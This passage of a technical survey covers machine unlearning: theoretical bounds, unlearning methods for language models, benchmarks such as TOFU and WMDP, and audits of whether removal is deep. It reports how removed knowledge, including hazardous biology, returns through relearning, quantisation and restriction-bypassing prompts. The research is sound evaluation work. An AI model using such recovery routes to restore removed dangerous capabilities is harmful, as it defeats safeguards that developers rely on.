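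Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, tested this on a small image transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover after another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

They argue that a guarantee of this kind can't offer both good accuracy and a large saving over retraining. If it covers every starting point, it also covers random weights. They prove that

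P(bad result from random weights) ≤ e^ε · P(bad result from the trained model) + 2δ,

where a bad result is one below some chosen level of accuracy. Suppose unlearning takes T steps and fails 5% of the time when it starts from the trained model. With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, it fails at most 14% of the time when it starts from random weights. Running it from random weights would then be a way to retrain in T steps, so T can't be much smaller than the time that retraining needs.

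Dolgova and Stich note that the argument applies only if the number of steps doesn't depend on the starting weights. They also note that it assumes retraining to a slightly weaker standard, such as failing 14% of the time instead of 5%, takes about as long as retraining to the original one. The gap between the two standards grows with ε, and in this example the inequality no longer rules anything out once ε reaches 3. They also prove a lower limit on the noise, but describe it as a limit of the existing proof technique, not of unlearning itself.

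Certified unlearning is defined by comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained on the retain set, so it doesn't require a guarantee for every starting point. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the convex methods, which set their noise by the distance between those two models. Dolgova and Stich do something similar for networks. They estimate the distance by training ten pairs of models, with and without a change to the data like the planned deletion, using the same random choices within each pair. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time instead of to all the weights at once.

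Deleting one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes took 0.85 minutes and gave a test accuracy of 83.4%, while retraining took 46 minutes and gave 86.1%. The 0.85 minutes can't include training the ten pairs, so the method saves time only if the developer can reuse the estimate for many similar deletions. The certificate also holds only if the estimated distance is large enough.

Deleting even a tiny part of the training data can greatly change the network that retraining produces. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, construct a dataset where this happens. Every example contains a shortcut, which is a number that reveals the label, and two other numbers. The product of those two numbers also predicts the label, except in the forget set, where it predicts the opposite label. The forget set can be arbitrarily small.

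Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data. The product has size 0.01 in the other 99% of examples and 0.99 in the forget set. The two groups contribute 0.99 × 0.01 and 0.01 × 0.99 with opposite signs, so they cancel exactly, and a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the product becomes useful, and a retrained network relies on it so heavily that the shortcut becomes negligible. To match retraining, an unlearning method therefore has to make the network learn the product, which it had not learned from the full data.

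Dolgova and colleagues analyse two common methods on this problem. Training on random labels for the forget set never reaches the same balance between the shortcut and the product as retraining, even with fine-tuning on the retain set. For a 1% forget set, the shortcut stays about 50 times as strong as the product. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set and is also a standard baseline for language models, eventually reaches the same balance as retraining. But the fraction of the retraining time it needs can be arbitrarily close to 1 if the shortcut is strong enough or the starting weights are small enough.

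The theorem concerns a very small quadratic network and data scaled to make the cancellation exact, so it doesn't show that gradient ascent is this slow on real networks. It also measures optimisation time rather than computation. Each step of gradient ascent uses only the forget set, here 1% of the data, so gradient ascent could still take far less computation than retraining.

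## Are the trained model and the forget set enough to unlearn?

Most of the methods in the previous section need at least part of the retain set, which isn't always available. People who download a language model rarely get its training data, and a developer may have lost the data or the right to use it.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study forget-only unlearning, where the unlearner gets the trained model and the forget set and has to produce a model close to the retraining target. Their lower bounds hold however much computing time the unlearner has, so they concern only the information it lacks.

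### Two datasets, one model

No forget-only method can unlearn correctly from the toy model in the first section, which stores only its largest training value. The same is true of a learner that separates negative from positive examples by placing a threshold at the smallest positive one. One training set has the positive examples 3 and 5, another has 3 and 9, and both have 1 as their only negative example. Both give the threshold 3. If we delete the example 3, retraining gives the threshold 5 for the first set and 9 for the second. A forget-only unlearner receives the same model and forget set in both cases, so it must have the same output distribution, which cannot be close to both "always 5" and "always 9".

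Noise can blur the difference, since the guarantee again allows noise in the retrained model too. Radić and colleagues rule out noise so large that it makes the models useless by requiring a small probability u that the noise moves a model by more than some distance r.

Now suppose N datasets all give the same trained model, and deleting the same forget set gives N retraining targets that are more than 2r apart. In the (ε, δ) definition with δ = 0, the theorem then gives two bounds (with natural logarithms):

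ε ≥ log(N(1 − u)) and ε ≥ log((N − 1)/(Nu)).

Radić and colleagues state the bound for Rényi divergence, which has an extra parameter, and the version here is the limiting case. With u = 0.1, ε must be at least 1.6 for two datasets, 6.8 for a thousand and 10 for 25,000. At ε = 10 the guarantee is almost worthless.

The proof of the first bound uses N non-overlapping balls of radius r, one around each target. Retraining on the i-th dataset and adding noise gives a model in the i-th ball with probability at least 1 − u, so under the guarantee the unlearner's output must land there with probability at least e^(−ε)(1 − u). But the unlearner has the same output distribution for all N datasets, so that distribution must put at least this much probability on every ball. Because the balls don't overlap, their total probability is at most 1. Therefore N · e^(−ε)(1 − u) ≤ 1, which rearranges to the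 first bound. The second bound comes from applying the same argument to the probability of missing each ball. This bound matters when the noise is small, because it goes to infinity as u goes to 0, even for two datasets.

Neither bound can be improved in general for the N datasets alone. If the noise turns each target into one of the others with equal probability, an unlearner that picks one of the N targets at random meets both bounds exactly, so no strategy does better than guessing.

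### Medians, support vector machines and other learners

The median has the same problem. The lists −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 both have median 0. After we delete two zeros from each, the medians are −10 and 10, which is as far apart as two medians can be if all data lie between −10 and 10.

A hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes with a line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, as far as possible from both. Radić and colleagues use a version where the line passes through the origin, which returns the shortest vector w such that y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every example x with label y = ±1. Suppose two datasets share the positive example (0.1, 0). The first also contains the positive example (0.1, 0.1) and the negative example (−0.1, −0.1), while the second contains the positive example (0.1, −0.1) and the negative example (−0.1, 0.1). Training on either dataset gives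 w = (10, 0). Retraining without the shared example gives (5, 5) for the first and (5, −5) for the second, which are 10 apart.

If we move all the points ten times closer to the origin, the gap becomes ten times larger, so it can grow without limit. If the unlearner adds noise of a fixed size, then no finite ε holds for all datasets, even for a single deletion. The size of the gap overstates how much the two classifiers differ, because the length of w doesn't affect the classifications. If the learner returns only the direction of w, the gap is the same at every scale. But the two directions are at right angles, so the classifiers still disagree on half the plane.

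Radić and colleagues chose these datasets by hand, but they also prove that similar ones exist for any learner that minimises the number of training errors, if the class of possible classifiers has a finite "teaching dimension" τ, meaning that each classifier in the class can be singled out with at most τ well-chosen examples. The dataset contains the examples that single out one classifier, h₀, repeated τ + 1 times, and the examples that single out another classifier, h, included once. On this dataset h₀ makes at most τ errors and every other classifier makes at least τ + 1, so the learner returns h₀ whichever h we chose. If the repeated examples, which are the forget set, are deleted, the learner returns h instead. The weakness of this construction is that the forget set makes up most of the data, typically three quarters of it for τ = 2, and few real deletion requests cover that much.

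The theorem does not apply to every learner. The differentially private ones in the previous section, for example, need no update after a deletion, but they are less accurate. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) proves a tight limit on how many examples any algorithm can unlearn if it stores nothing besides the model.

### How much a model has to store

A learner that encodes its whole training set in the model can fulfill any deletion request. Radić and colleagues ask how much a learner must store to do this, measured by mutual information, the number of bits the model reveals about a randomly drawn dataset.

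For the threshold learner, N is now the number of positions on the line and n is the number of examples. The construction divides the line into n stretches of N/n positions, places one example at random in each, and labels the examples negative up to a known stretch and positive from there on. Ordinary training keeps only the smallest positive example. Its stretch is known, so its exact position carries log(N/n) bits.

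A deletion request can remove the k smallest positive examples, for any k from 1 to m, and the retrained model would then reveal the next smallest. Any of these requests could come, so the original model has to contain all m answers, each of which is a new random position. Exact unlearning therefore takes at least m log(N/n) bits. Approximate unlearning takes at least a constant times that, as long as the guarantee isn't too weak.

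With 1,024,000 positions and 1,000 examples, ordinary training keeps 10 bits, but handling requests to delete up to 500 examples takes 5,000 bits. With ε = 1 and noise that changes the model 1% of the time, the bound is still about 4,770 bits. It disappears at about ε = 4.6. The exact bound is nearly tight, because keeping the m + 1 smallest positive examples is always enough. In the first example, keeping the second smallest would have been enough to choose between 5 and 9. But a threshold is a single number and can't hold such a list, so the learner would have to output a different kind of model.

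In ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights, datasets that need different updates can produce the same trained model. Suppose each example belongs to one category, and a category has C examples labelled +1 and C labelled −1. The labels cancel, so the fitted coefficient is 0 whatever C is. If we delete one +1 example and λ is 1, retraining gives −1/(2C), which is −1/2, −1/4 or −1/6 for C = 1, 2 or 3. The missing number is the retain set's curvature, which the Newton step uses. A developer who had kept a count of the examples in each category could unlearn exactly.

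### Choosing a learner that needs less memory

The threshold bound applies to the rule of picking the smallest positive example, and other rules need much less memory. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) shows that thresholds have a space-efficient scheme for any number of deletions, provided the developer can choose the rule and some threshold fits all the data.

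Binary search is one rule that works. It starts with the threshold in the middle of the line. If any examples contradict that threshold, it stores how many, moves to the middle of the half they point to, and continues until no example contradicts the threshold. To delete examples, it subtracts them from the stored counts and returns the first threshold whose count is zero.

On a line from 1 to 10, both of our datasets lead the search to 6 and then to 3. The threshold 6 contradicts two examples in the dataset with positives 3 and 5, but only one in the dataset with positives 3 and 9. Deleting 3 lowers these counts to 1 and 0, so the unlearner returns 3 for the first dataset and 6 for the second, as retraining with the same rule would. On the line with 1,024,000 positions, about 20 counts of 10 bits each are enough, or about 200 bits instead of 5,000.

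Some problems have no such shortcut. In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) let the learner save any information for the unlearner. They mostly study the simple task of deciding whether any classifier in a given class still fits all the remaining examples. For thresholds, even this requires saving an amount of information proportional to the size of the dataset.

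To see why, suppose k positive examples sit at known positions, each with a negative example just to its left or right, depending on a secret bit. No threshold can fit a negative example to the right of a positive one. If we delete every positive example except the last, a threshold fits the rest only if the last negative example is on the left, so checking whether one fits reveals the last bit. We can then query the same notes again, deleting the last pair and every positive example before the next-to-last, to get the bit before it. Repeating this recovers all k bits, so the notes must be at least k bits long for 2k examples.

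More generally, the memory needed is at least of order min(n, e), where e is the class's eluder dimension. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest list of inputs where each label can still be in doubt after we have seen the earlier labels. It can be very large even for classes that are easy to learn, such as thresholds.

Limiting the number of deletions can reduce how much must be stored. Storing every example whose removal would make a fit possible is enough to handle one deletion. For linear classifiers with d inputs, there are at most d + 2 such examples, regardless of the dataset's size, so at most 12 when d = 10. For k deletions, the bound grows roughly as d^k and exceeds a million when d = 10 and k = 6.

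Ghazi and colleagues also propose spreading the memory among the people who supplied the data. Each person gets a small encrypted "ticket" and returns it with any deletion request. For the smallest-positive rule, a ticket can contain the smallest positive example in each of about log₂ n blocks that together cover everyone else's data. The total storage still grows with n, but no party has to store much.

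Radić and colleagues describe their bounds as complementary to those of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, which depend only on the class of classifiers and so are the same for any two learning rules for that class. Radić and colleagues also say that the earlier bounds aren't for forget-only algorithms. But a trained model is one kind of note, so the earlier bounds also limit forget-only methods wherever they apply.

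### Matching only what the system keeps

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, relax the guarantee instead. They argue that an attacker can't steal data the system never stored, so an unlearned model needn't match one retrained on examples the system discarded. Under their definition, every training set S must have a subset S′, chosen before the forget set U is known. After unlearning, everything the system holds must have almost the same distribution as if it had trained on S′ without U. If S′ is all of S and the system holds only the model, this is the usual definition.

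For a support vector machine, S′ can be the support vectors, the few examples that determine where the line goes. Deleting any other example requires no change to the model, and deleting a support vector means retraining on the remaining support vectors. In our threshold example, S′ would be 1 and 3. Deleting 3 leaves only the negative example 1 in both cases, so there is no longer a choice between 5 and 9.

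This makes the system less accurate, because it no longer has any information about where the positive numbers start. Lu and colleagues therefore base their algorithm for linear classification on selective sampling, in which the learner chooses which examples to use as it goes through the data. The algorithm achieves exact system-aware unlearning with memory that grows more slowly than the dataset. They cite the bounds of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues as proof that this is impossible under the usual definition of unlearning.

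They also state a theorem that the stored examples never reveal more about the deleted ones than the full retain set would. Their proof doesn't account for the deleted examples' influence on which others the system stores. Suppose a threshold learner stores only the smallest positive example, the retained examples are always 5 and 9, and the deleted example is either 3 or 20. The retain set is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reveal which example was deleted. But after the deletion, the store is empty if the example was 3 and contains 5 if it was 20. The store therefore reveals which example was deleted, even though the system satisfies the definition perfectly.

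### Large networks

Radić and colleagues leave it to future work to apply their bounds to modern networks. Large networks memorise much of their training data, so they may already contain some of what a later deletion needs. They can't contain all of that data, because a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights holds at most 14 gigabytes, while its training text may run to terabytes. The bounds also don't specify which information the model should keep or in what form. Even if the weights contain the needed information, extracting it could take too much computation.

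The impossibility theorem gives a useful bound only when the retraining targets are clearly separated. They may not be when the request is to delete one web page out of billions, which may change a network less than the random choices in training do. Radić and colleagues observe that the forget-only methods that work in practice typically rely on a harmless request, a stable model, a substitute for the retain set such as synthetic data, or a weaker standard than matching retraining. Methods for language models mostly use a weaker standard, and nobody knows whether it can be met with much less stored information. When such a method fails, we can't yet tell whether the model lacked the necessary information or the method didn't use it.

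## Do unlearning methods remove a language model's capability or only suppress it?

Most unlearning methods are meant to make a language model stop giving certain answers while still doing everything else well. A model can meet this standard whether the information is gone from its weights or is still there but no longer affects its output. The difference matters when somebody trains the model further. Any network can learn a topic with enough training, so the unlearned model should be compared with one that never learned the topic. If the unlearned model picks up the capability much faster, unlearning had mostly suppressed it.

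### Three ways to write the loss

Ordinary training minimises −log p(y | x; θ), where p is the probability that the model gives the right continuation y of a text x. Gradient ascent maximises the same quantity on the forget set, which means minimising

L_GA(θ) = average over the forget set of log p(y | x; θ).

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the training update, but it doesn't retrace the path that training took. It raises the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer it is meant to forget. Suppose p depends on a single score z through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of log p with respect to z is then 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 99% and 0.999 when p is 0.1%. Gradient ascent therefore starts slowly and makes its largest updates when the model is already very unlikely to give the answer. The loss has no upper limit, so the updates don't stop on their own. Because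 the same weights also process other text, the model can lose the ability to write at all. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) calls this catastrophic collapse.

The usual fix, GradDiff, adds the ordinary loss on a retain set. The gradients of its two loss terms conflict, and Lee and colleagues call the balance between them fragile.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the push fade instead. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

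(2/β) · log(1 + r^β).

The NPO loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of L_GA with each example weighted by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, the weight is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the probability has dropped to a hundredth of its old value. As β approaches 0, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. A later variant, SimNPO, leaves out the comparison with the old model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

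RMU, from the 2024 paper that introduced the WMDP benchmark, ignores the model's answers and works on the hidden state h, the list of numbers that one chosen layer produces for each token. It minimises

average over forget text of ‖h(x; θ) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain text of ‖h(x; θ) − h(x; θ₀)‖²,

where u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, α balances the two terms and θ₀ are the old weights. On the unwanted topic the later layers then receive a meaningless signal. RMU usually changes only some feed-forward weights in a few layers, while gradient ascent and NPO can change every weight. The layers after the chosen one keep their old weights, including whatever they store about the topic.

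Some methods teach a replacement answer. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to say "I don't know", and AltPO trains it to give plausible alternative answers. UNDIAL trains the model on its own outputs, adjusted to make the unwanted answers less likely. Developers can also subtract a task vector, as described earlier.

### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. One question asks for the full name of an author born in Taipei in 1991 who writes about leadership, and the answer is Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors takes little compute and produces the retrained model that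 unlearning tries to match.

The MUSE benchmark tests unlearning on real news articles and books. According to *K-Bench* (2026), it evaluates six properties. Two are whether the model can continue a passage from the forget set word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. The other four are privacy leakage, retained ability, and how well the method works with larger forget sets and with repeated unlearning requests.

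WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge described in the first section, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that, unlike the models tested on TOFU, the model usually tested on WMDP, Zephyr-7B, was never fine-tuned on the forget data. Its knowledge comes from general training, and nobody has a copy trained without that knowledge, so there is no retraining target to compare with. In the original experiments, RMU reduced Zephyr's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by about one point.

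Lee and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, using a model with about a billion weights and choosing the best settings for each method. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, retained ability and privacy, so a score near zero on any of the three brings the overall score near zero. Privacy here means how hard it is to tell that the model ever saw the forget set. The table also shows their measure of depth, explained below, where 1 means the information is as absent as in a model that never learned it.

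| Method | Overall score | Depth of removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AltPO | 0.784 | 0.816 |
| NPO | 0.752 | 0.619 |
| SimNPO | 0.733 | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | 0.720 | 0.686 |
| GradDiff | 0.686 | 0.515 |
| RMU | 0.631 | 0.667 |
| UNDIAL | 0.088 | 0.871 |
| IdkNLL | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The last two methods score so low overall because of their privacy scores. The settings also matter a lot. Choosing NPO's settings with depth in mind led to a higher learning rate and raised its depth score by 0.199, more than the gap between NPO and AltPO.

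*EvoMU* (2026) reports that on MUSE, several methods make the model forget the books well but badly damage what it should keep. Its own method, which searches for loss functions automatically, preserves much more. On the news articles, it retains as much ability as any method compared and leaks much less about which articles the model was trained on.

### Is the information still inside?

Lee and colleagues measure the depth of unlearning using a full model trained on all the data, a model retrained without the forget set, and the unlearned model. They run the full model on a forget-set question and overwrite its hidden states at one layer with those of the retrained model. If the right answer becomes less likely, that layer normally carries the information. They then repeat this with hidden states from the unlearned model. If the full model can still produce the answer, the information was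 still in those states. The score is the drop in the answer's likelihood with the unlearned model's states as a fraction of the drop with the retrained model's, averaged over layers and questions.

In a check of the scoring, models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. A threshold of 0.77 best separates models that learned the facts from models that didn't. Of the methods in the table, only AltPO and UNDIAL removed the information by that standard.

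The average can hide large differences between questions. In one IdkNLL model, yes/no questions scored 0.624, while questions asking for names, book titles or descriptions all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that training reaches deeper layers for yes/no questions because "I don't know" partly negates a "yes". They suggest that it changes only the output when the answer is an author's name, because "I don't know" is unrelated in meaning to the name.

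In a much larger second audit, *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 publicly released models unlearned on TOFU with the same eight methods. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name, and kept only those where the model didn't output the name either. They translated the hidden states of the middle and later layers into words, using a linear approximation of the layers that follow, and checked whether part of the name was among the top ten candidates. On a scale where 0 is the retrained model and 1 the original, the median unlearned model scored 0.69. In 85% of the models the name was more accessible than in the retrained model, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant.

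The two audits' results agree fairly well overall, with a rank correlation of −0.72 (negative because the first measures removal and the second measures what remains). The results differ for NPO. Its median in the second audit was 0.00, the best of any method, but its best-scoring model in the first showed only moderately deep removal. The second audit can miss information stored in a form that the approximation can't decode. Lee and colleagues show this problem for a simpler method of translating hidden states into words. That method gave a figure of 80% erased for one fact, while overwriting the states gave 21%.

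Being able to read information out of a network doesn't always show that the network remembered it, either. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers that had forgotten whole classes. They froze all the layers except the last and trained a new last layer on all the data, including the forgotten class. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for networks that forgot one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

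| Network | Its own answers | With a new last layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0% | 67.1% |
| Random labels for the forgotten class | 0% | 92.5% |
| SalUn (random labels, only the most relevant weights) | 0% | 92.6% |

The networks trained on random labels had barely changed below the last layer, and changing only that layer was enough to reduce accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. But the retrained network also reached 77.4%, because features learned from other photographs help a network recognise aeroplanes. With CIFAR-100 it reached 85.2%, above the original network's 75.0%. So only the amount by which an unlearned network exceeds the retrained one is evidence against the unlearning method.

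Gao and colleagues propose tying the last layer to the average features of each class, so that the network can't forget by changing that layer alone. They write that this consistently brings the recoverable accuracy below that of the retrained network, but not all their results show this. With random labels on CIFAR-10, the recoverable accuracy was 85.7%, and the network's own answers were still right 80.7% of the time. Accuracy below the retrained network's would be an error in data unlearning, so it makes sense as a goal only for capability unlearning.

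A simpler test for language models is to rephrase the question. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small models from five families and built a reference model for each that had learned only the facts to be kept. An unlearned model passed if it closely matched its reference model on the phrasings used in training. The models that passed still had a much lower loss on new paraphrases of the forgotten facts than on facts they had never seen. The difference averaged 2.82, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher.

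After gradient ascent or NPO, the models assigned far lower probability to the trained phrasings than the reference model did, and far too high a probability to the facts they were meant to keep. The effect of subtracting a task vector carried over better to new phrasings, but it damaged the retained facts more. None of these tests required changing the unlearned model, so even suppression was incomplete.

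*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) tests models at points along a straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. On the MUSE benchmark, the model first stops repeating passages word for word and only later loses the underlying facts. Stopping early can therefore produce a model that appears to have forgotten more than it has.

### How easily does a capability come back?

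In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten material and then question it about the rest. If it recalls facts that were not in the new training data, those facts must have remained in its weights, unless it could guess them. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that leading methods left more than 88% of the knowledge recoverable in this way. The 2026 paper also reports that fine-tuning on an unrelated, harmless task can undo unlearning.

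On TOFU, Song and colleagues found much larger differences between models. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the right answer rose to at least half that of the original model's answer. The table compares deeply and shallowly unlearned models, as classified by an independent depth measure from Lee and colleagues.

| Model | Depth | Answers revived | Retained ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
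| GradDiff, deep | 0.97 | 2.5% | 0.56 |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.34 | 80.0% | 0.44 |
| RMU, deep | 0.99 | 0% | not given |
| RMU, shallow | 0.17 | 69.5% | not given |
| IdkDPO | 0.81 | 2.0% | 0.57 |

The deep GradDiff model is good evidence that a standard method can remove information without ruining the model, since it kept more ability than the shallow one. The result for deep RMU is harder to interpret, because a badly damaged model would also fail to recover the information. TOFU is also a favourable case for removal, because the model learned about the authors in one short, recent round of fine-tuning, whereas knowledge from general training overlaps with much else that the model has to keep.

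The amount of information accessible before relearning predicts fairly well how quickly a model will recover (a rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of training steps). It predicts less well how much will return (a correlation of 0.35, or 0.18 among models that had passed the usual forgetting test), and it hardly predicts which facts will return. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning often blocks a shared route by which the model retrieves facts, so reopening the route for a few facts reopens it for many others.

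In another experiment, the training loss included the accessibility measure as a penalty. Strengthening the penalty lowered accessibility from 0.67 to 0.55 but raised the share of revived answers from 28% to 39%, and the depth score hardly changed. The model had learned to keep the information out of the places where accessibility was measured.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, want unlearning to maximise the time that relearning takes. If E(t) is the model's error on the forget set after t steps of relearning and E* the lowest error it can reach, their measure is

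delay = ∫ (E(t) − E*) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

A long relearning delay, measured by summing the excess error over the relearning steps, can come from slow relearning or just from a bad starting point. If the excess error starts at 4 and halves at every step, the total is 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. If it starts at 8, the total is 16, although the model relearns at the same rate. A method that maximises the delay may therefore do so by making the model worse than one that never saw the data. Tran and Woo prove that, for convex losses, the delay is at most the initial excess error multiplied by the condition number, a measure of how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. A developer who wants protection would need a guaranteed minimum delay, but Tran and Woo's lower bound is zero.

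Quantisation can undo unlearning without further training. It rounds each weight to one of a few values, or 16 values at 4 bits. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49. Both round to 0.5, so the change disappears. Smaller changes are more likely to disappear this way. The 2025 paper *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found that unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities left 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove at full precision, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

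Lee and colleagues more recently found a smaller effect. When they rounded their unlearned TOFU models to 4 bits, most measures of what the models remembered changed by only a few percent. Relearning changed the same measures much more. Much of the difference between the two studies is probably due to how far unlearning moved the weights, though the models and data also differ.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a related weakness of NPO. NPO tends to end at a sharp minimum, where the loss rises steeply in all directions, so a small change in the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. Training for a flatter minimum helps against both relearning and prompts designed to bypass the model's restrictions.

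### Acting earlier, or paying more

Developers could instead keep a model from learning the capability in the first place by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The models did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models treated with post-training methods could resist. But they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

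Filtering requires labels for the whole training set and will still miss some unwanted text. Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) tolerates missing labels better. Before training, the developer reserves some of the network's weights for the capability to be removed. Training on examples labelled as relevant to that capability changes only the reserved weights, which the developer deletes after training. The network tends to use these weights for relevant unlabelled examples too, so deleting them also removes some of what it learned from those examples.

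The developer also avoids a hard search by choosing in advance where in the network to put the capability. Finding the smallest set of neurons that carries a capability in a trained network is NP-hard. However, some of the capability may still have ended up outside the chosen location.

A successor from 2025, selective gradient masking, removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. It handled labelling mistakes better than filtering did. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after RMU.

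If the model already exists, the developer can unlearn first and then train a fresh network to imitate the result. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a 2025 paper, shows why this might be needed with an experiment. It takes a model that has a capability and trains it to imitate one that never had it, which is about as good a target as unlearning could have. The two models then behave almost identically, but the first still regains the capability quickly, so changing a network's behaviour can leave most of the mechanism that produced the capability in place.

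A student network that starts from random weights retains nothing from the old model and learns only from the unlearned model's outputs. The paper also proposes a compromise called UNDO, which starts the student as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise makes removal more durable but requires more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

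| Approach | Cost | Durability | Scale of the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning methods (GradDiff, NPO, RMU) | Small fraction of training | From almost none to good on TOFU, poor for older knowledge | Mostly 1 to 8 billion weights |
| Filtering pretraining data | Under 1% extra, or full retraining if the model exists | Resisted 10,000 steps of related training | 6.9 billion weights |
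| Reserving weights during training | Labels and a modified training run | Seven times as many steps as RMU | 254 million weights for the successor |
| Unlearning, adding noise, then distilling | 60% to 80% of retraining | Equal to filtered retraining on artificial tasks | Up to about 2 billion weights |

The durability results come from different tests, so they allow only a rough comparison. The models are all much smaller than the largest current ones, and it isn't clear that the results would carry over. For example, a larger model might learn more from the few documents that a filter misses.

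### One removal after another

Developers will receive removal requests for as long as a model is in use. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* that gradient-based methods have a structural problem handling repeated requests. They analyse methods that minimise λ times the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set.

In a model with a single weight θ, a loss of ½(θ − y)² on the forgotten examples and no retain set, each step of gradient ascent with learning rate 0.1 multiplies the distance between θ and y by 1.1. After 50 requests, with one step each, the distance is 117 times as large. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. If T requests share some directions in weight space, and the forget loss curves more strongly in those directions than the retain loss weighted by λ, the repeated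 updates amplify any component along them by at least (1 + ρ)^T, where ρ measures how much stronger the curvature is. The result extends to networks that behave almost linearly in their weights during training.

The weights of a useful model can't keep growing like this. Shi and colleagues argue that later updates must therefore either avoid the shared directions, so new requests fail, or cancel earlier updates, so forgotten material returns. This step is informal and not part of the theorem. The theorem's assumption about curvature is also restrictive. If the forget and retain sets come from the same distribution, the two losses curve about equally, and the growth disappears once λ reaches 1.

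Both failures occurred in their experiments on image classifiers. When every request removed 1% of the training images at random, all five methods became less and less effective at forgetting. By the last request, accuracy on the images to be forgotten was about 33% higher than when the same method handled a single request. When the requests removed whole classes, two methods kept forgetting each new class, but many of the classes forgotten earlier came back. The updates also became smaller over time, as the theory suggests.

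However, one of the five methods only fine-tunes on the retain set and never raises the loss on the forget set. Its forgetting also deteriorated, so growth caused by gradient ascent can't be the whole explanation. The measure is also questionable for random images. A model that never saw them would still classify many correctly, so higher accuracy may bring the unlearned model closer to the retraining target.

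With language models, loss of retained ability is often the more visible problem. *FIT to Forget* (2026) finds that a single removal by gradient ascent does little harm to Llama-3-8B, but that performance declines rapidly within 25 successive requests. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), SimNPO lost 37% of its score on retained knowledge over four requests on MUSE's news articles. A version that also pushes the hidden states for forgotten and retained text apart lost only 3%. But its forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60 while SimNPO's rose from 0.56 to 1.00, so the two ended up close overall. Using a weaker form of the extra term was worse than leaving it out, and retained knowledge collapsed by the third request.

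Unlearning can work well over a short sequence of requests. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 TOFU examples in five rounds, and throughout, the model's behavior on the forgotten examples stayed close to that of a model retrained without them. For longer sequences, *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) restricts each update to directions that hardly affect earlier removals, much as AlphaEdit does for the keys it preserves. It reports that this preserves the model's other abilities better than other continual methods do, without weakening the forgetting. However, every protected removal leaves fewer directions for the next one. As with edits, a developer who has the original weights could instead handle all requests to date in one batch, but each new request would then take more computation.

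### Where nobody outside can change the weights

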